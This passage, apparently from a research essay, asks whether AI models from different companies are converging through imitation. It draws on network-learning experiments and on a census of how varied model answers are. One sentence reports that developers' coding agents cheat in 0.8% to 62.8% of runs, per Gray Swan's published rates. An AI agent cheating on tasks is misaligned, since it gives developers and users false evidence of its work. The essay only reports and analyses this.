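which means that x must be above 0.4. If fewer than 40% of developers use the method, it will tend to disappear even though it is better.

Conformity can preserve differences between groups only if the groups are fairly separate. In the one-word census, the averages for Chinese and American developers differed by only 0.05 bits. The whole industry looks like a single group in this trait, so conformity would remove variation.

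### What happens in partly connected groups

If a group copies its best member too quickly, everyone may settle on a good solution before anyone finds a better one. Several simulations and experiments have tested this by changing who can learn from whom.

March (1991), in *Exploration and Exploitation in Organizational Learning*, simulated an organisation with a set of official beliefs. Members gradually adopt these beliefs, and the organisation revises them to match the members who are right more often. When members learn fast, they all come to agree before the organisation can learn from those who disagreed. Slower learning keeps members' beliefs different for longer, so the official beliefs end up more accurate. Moderate turnover also helps when members learn fast, because newcomers bring in different beliefs.

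March also found that slow learners contribute most of the gain and fast learners receive most of it. The same could be true of AI companies. An industry may do better if some developers ignore their rivals and explore, but each developer has a reason to let another company pay for the exploration.

In *The Network Structure of Exploration and Exploitation* (2007), David Lazer and Allan Friedman simulated 100 agents working on the same problem. A solution consisted of 20 yes-or-no choices, and the value of each choice depended on several others, much as in a training recipe. Each agent copied a better solution if it could see one. Otherwise it tried changing one of its choices. When all the agents could see each other, the group improved fastest at first but soon stopped. Good solutions spread more slowly when the agents formed a line and saw only their neighbours, but the group reached better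 solutions in the end.

#### An experiment with people

In *Partial connectivity increases cultural accumulation within groups*, Derex and Boyd (2016) found a similar effect in groups of six volunteers. Each volunteer had 72 attempts to improve a virtual medicine by combining three ingredients at a time. Good combinations unlocked new ingredients along either of two paths, A and B. Each path had three levels, and going beyond the third level required ingredients from both paths.

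In fully connected groups, everyone saw the others' medicines after every attempt. Each partly connected group consisted of three pairs, and from the 36th attempt on, members occasionally visited other pairs.

| Result | Fully connected groups | Partly connected groups |
|---|---|---|
| Reached the third level of path A | 50% | 91.7% |
| Reached the third level of path B | 33.3% | 66.7% |
| Reached both | 0% | 58.3% |

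The fully connected groups led at first. Their volunteers adopted a useful new ingredient within two attempts in almost 70% of cases, so each group soon followed a single path. These groups found their best medicine after 35 attempts on average and then stopped improving, because starting again on the other path would have meant giving up a good score for a poor one. Every partly connected group that completed both paths went on to combine them.

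Separation did not always help. In three of the five partly connected groups that failed, all the pairs had chosen the same path, so they had nothing to combine. Derex and Boyd also describe two groups whose pairs started on different paths but switched to the same one once they met.

An earlier experiment by Winter Mason and Duncan Watts had the opposite result: better-connected groups did better on a difficult problem. Derex and Boyd attribute the difference to the kind of problem. Mason and Watts's volunteers searched a map for the best location and could jump anywhere on it, so a group stuck in one place could leave at any time. In the medicine experiment, groups could make the best combinations only after someone had worked through the earlier steps.

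A developer training an AI model can change a single setting in an afternoon and change it back if the results are worse. But an approach that needs its own software, data and experienced staff takes years to build up, and a company that abandons it can't easily return. Fast imitation is therefore more of a threat to variation in whole approaches than to variation in settings.

#### How much contact is best

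Later work mostly supports an intermediate amount of contact. Derex, Perreault and Boyd (2018), in *Divide and conquer*, conclude that a moderately fragmented population accumulates the most culture, since small isolated groups also lose knowledge. In the simulations of *Mutual benefits of social learning and algorithmic mediation for cumulative culture*, adding links always raised the highest level of development a population reached. But it also reduced the number of different innovations, and the average payoff was highest at an intermediate number of links.

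In the model in *Copy or collaborate?* (2025), sparse networks do better when agents mostly copy each other, and dense networks do better when agents work together on new solutions. Competing AI companies mostly copy. In *Facts and Figuring*, Shore, Bernstein and Lazer (2015) found that people in closely knit parts of a 16-person network gathered more varied information but proposed less varied theories. An industry could similarly produce many different test results but explain them all in the same way.

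Time between contacts can preserve variation, as distance can. An experiment described in *collective cognition*, a collection of research summaries, compared constant contact with intermittent contact. Constant contact raised the average quality of solutions but lowered the quality of the best ones. Intermittent contact kept the benefit to the average without discouraging people from exploring. Contact between AI companies is closer to intermittent, because they learn most about a rival's model when it comes out and then spend months on their own next release.

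Secrecy, limits on access and delays in publication slow the spread of good methods. They therefore also give different approaches time to develop, which is probably an unintended side effect. The evidence for this comes from simulations and short games, so it is little help in judging how much secrecy would be best for AI. These studies also measure how good a group's solutions become, not how strongly selection acts on them.

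### Which traits converge

The speed of imitation differs from trait to trait, so each trait needs its own estimate of c. In the imitation model, c is a transmission ratio between a rival and its imitator. If the rival's trait had been 10 points higher, the imitator's would be 10c points higher.

Developers copy visible skills on purpose. The DAPO team's first attempt to reproduce DeepSeek's reasoning method achieved 64% of the gain on a mathematics exam. If every developer closed 64% of the gap in each round, the variance between them would settle at 1.15 times the variance that new work adds each round. Developers would then differ in mathematical skill mainly because of what each had done since the last round.

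Developers don't deliberately copy a disposition that nobody measures, but a model may still acquire it by training on distilled text. The earlier estimates of Claude's influence on three Chinese companies can serve as rough values of c for a trait such as caution.

| If every developer imitated as much as | c | Variance, as a multiple of fresh novelty |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax | 0.19–0.30 | 2.0–2.9 |
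| Moonshot | 0.07–0.14 | 3.8–7.4 |
| DeepSeek | Under 0.01 | Over 50 |

These figures are as uncertain as the estimates behind them. Even at MiniMax's rate, though, successors would keep 70% to 81% of what set their parents apart, compared with 36% for mathematics, the copied skill. Selection among developers should therefore act more effectively on unmeasured dispositions than on the skills that companies compete over, if those dispositions affect which models succeed.

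Developers have been copying one another's programming methods for years, yet their agents still cheat in anywhere from 0.8% to 62.8% of runs. Now that Gray Swan publishes these rates, every developer can see the gap between its own models and the best, and all of them have the same target. The rates could therefore converge within a few releases, even if no one copies a rival's method or text.

### Whether releases are becoming more alike

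The one-word census can test directly for convergence because it covers several releases from each of six companies. A model scores low when it gives the same answers as most other models, so scores should fall if models are converging. To keep differences between companies from distorting the result, Parikh compared each model with the average for its own company. Across 58 models, the correlation between release order and score was −0.27. When Parikh randomly shuffled release order within each company, only about 4% of the shuffles gave a correlation that strong (p = 0.042).

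| Company's models | Correlation with release order | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | −0.95 | Fell from 2.11 to 1.13 bits, then 1.20 |
| Grok | −0.60 | Fell from 1.82 to 1.17, then stayed flat |
| GPT | −0.47 | Fell from 2.06 to 1.24 |
| Qwen | Not given for all models | Fell from 1.98 to between 1.20 and 1.57 |
| Claude | −0.53 for the first nine | Fell from 2.29 to 1.00, then partly reversed |
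| DeepSeek | None given | Rose and fell |

The reversal in Claude came with its fifth generation. Opus 4.5 scored 1.00 bits, but Fable 5 scored 1.76, Opus 5 1.67 and Sonnet 5.5 1.98. Other recent Claude models, including Sonnet 5 at 1.19 and Opus 5.5 at 1.35, stayed close to the common answers. One developer can evidently move away from its rivals and partly back within a few releases.

The overall trend is weaker once model size is taken into account. Companies have released more small, fast models recently, and these may give more conventional answers regardless of when they were released. When Parikh followed small models and flagships separately, the correlation shrank to −0.12, which chance could easily produce (p = 0.42). Leaving out Claude makes it −0.40 (p = 0.014), but Parikh chose to do this after seeing the results, so that figure deserves less trust. The results don't show a general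 law. As Parikh concludes, four companies' models became more conventional and Claude's reversed direction.

The census also compares old models with a field made up mostly of new ones, which could make the old ones look unusual. When Parikh used equal numbers of models from three periods as the comparison instead, the ranking hardly changed.

The decline was sharpest in categories where one answer makes up at least 80% of the total. In those categories, the companies' oldest models averaged 1.04 bits and their newest 0.48. In categories without a dominant answer, the average fell only from 2.90 to 2.51 bits.

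Models can move towards the common answers while companies still differ in how conventional their models are. The six companies' earliest models average 2.03 bits, with a standard deviation of 0.16. Their latest (taking Opus 5.5 for Claude, V4 Pro for DeepSeek and the largest Qwen 3.8) average 1.33, with a standard deviation of 0.24. DeepSeek, at 1.81, accounts for most of that spread. Six companies are too few to show that the spread has grown, but there is no sign that it has shrunk. So the answers themselves now vary less, but selection for or against conventional models would still have about as much variation to act on as before.

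### Why convergence does not prove imitation

Dolphins and sharks have similar shapes because both swim fast, although neither inherited its shape from the other. AI models could also become similar without copying each other. The imitation model can't rule this out, since its equation for variance is the same whether the common target is a rival's model, a popular test or the average customer's taste. There are at least three other explanations.

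Developers train on much the same data. Base models tend to give the common answers even before developers turn them into assistants, and the assistants may then be trained on similar examples written by other AI models. Jiang and colleagues suggest that shared data pipelines or contamination by AI-written text may have caused the similarity they found, but say the causes remain unclear.

Parikh partly traced the source of one answer. When asked 200 times to pick a word, the base model of OLMo 3.1 32B never produced "serendipity". After fine-tuning on examples, it produced the word 14% of the time. The word appeared in only 395 of 2.15 million examples, but it was the word most often returned by an imaginary random-word tool in the training data. If other developers use data written in the same way, their models could come to favour the same word without copying OLMo or each other. However,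 the link between the training data and the answer is only a correlation, and two smaller models in the study never produced the word even after fine-tuning.

Developers also use the same methods. Parikh compared the two settings in 25 models that can answer with or without reasoning first. The average score was 2.10 bits without reasoning and 1.54 bits with the models' usual settings, and 22 of the 25 were more conventional with the usual settings. That difference of 0.56 bits is more than half the decline in Gemini's scores, so some of the trend may have come from the spread of reasoning. In that case, companies copied a method from one another, and the conventional answers were a side effect.

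DeepSeek's models differ in how much their answers vary, even when they share a training method. V3-0324 learned from the answers of DeepSeek's reasoning model R1, and it gave the same answer eight times out of eight in 35 of the 96 categories. V3.2 also has AI-written reasoning in its ancestry, but it did so in only 7 and is one of the least conventional models in the census.

Finally, developers serve similar customers and use similar judges. If people everywhere prefer polite, well-organised answers, each company will move towards them on its own. Many developers also use AI models to grade answers during training, and Parikh reports that Jiang and colleagues found that such graders prefer the most common kinds of answer. Two companies with similar graders would converge even if neither had seen the other's model.

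These explanations make different predictions, so researchers can test them against one another. If shared data is the cause, base models should already be alike. If a shared method is the cause, models should differ again when the method is switched off, as they partly do when reasoning is switched off. If a developer is imitating a particular rival, its model should show traces of that rival's model, especially unusual ones, but only after the rival's model has come out.

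The census contains little evidence of this last kind. Parikh tested all 5,460 pairs of models for shared rare answers, and a simple test picked out 259 pairs. But some models avoid common answers more than others, and some stray further from them, so two such models will sometimes give the same rare answer by chance. After Parikh allowed for both tendencies, no pair stood out. With only 96 categories, the test could easily miss real copying between two models.

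One example shows why these adjustments are necessary. When asked for a fruit, most models say apple, but Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra each said mango eight times out of eight. Mango makes up 77% of all answers other than apple, so two models that don't say apple will probably both say mango even without a shared quirk.

Fable 5's choice of gouda, where most models name cheddar, could provide a better test. If later models from companies known to have trained on Fable 5's answers began to name gouda, while models from companies without access to Claude did not, imitation would be a much better explanation than shared data or customers. The comparison would need many such quirks, chosen before the later models came out, because someone who searches through enough answers will always find a few that match.
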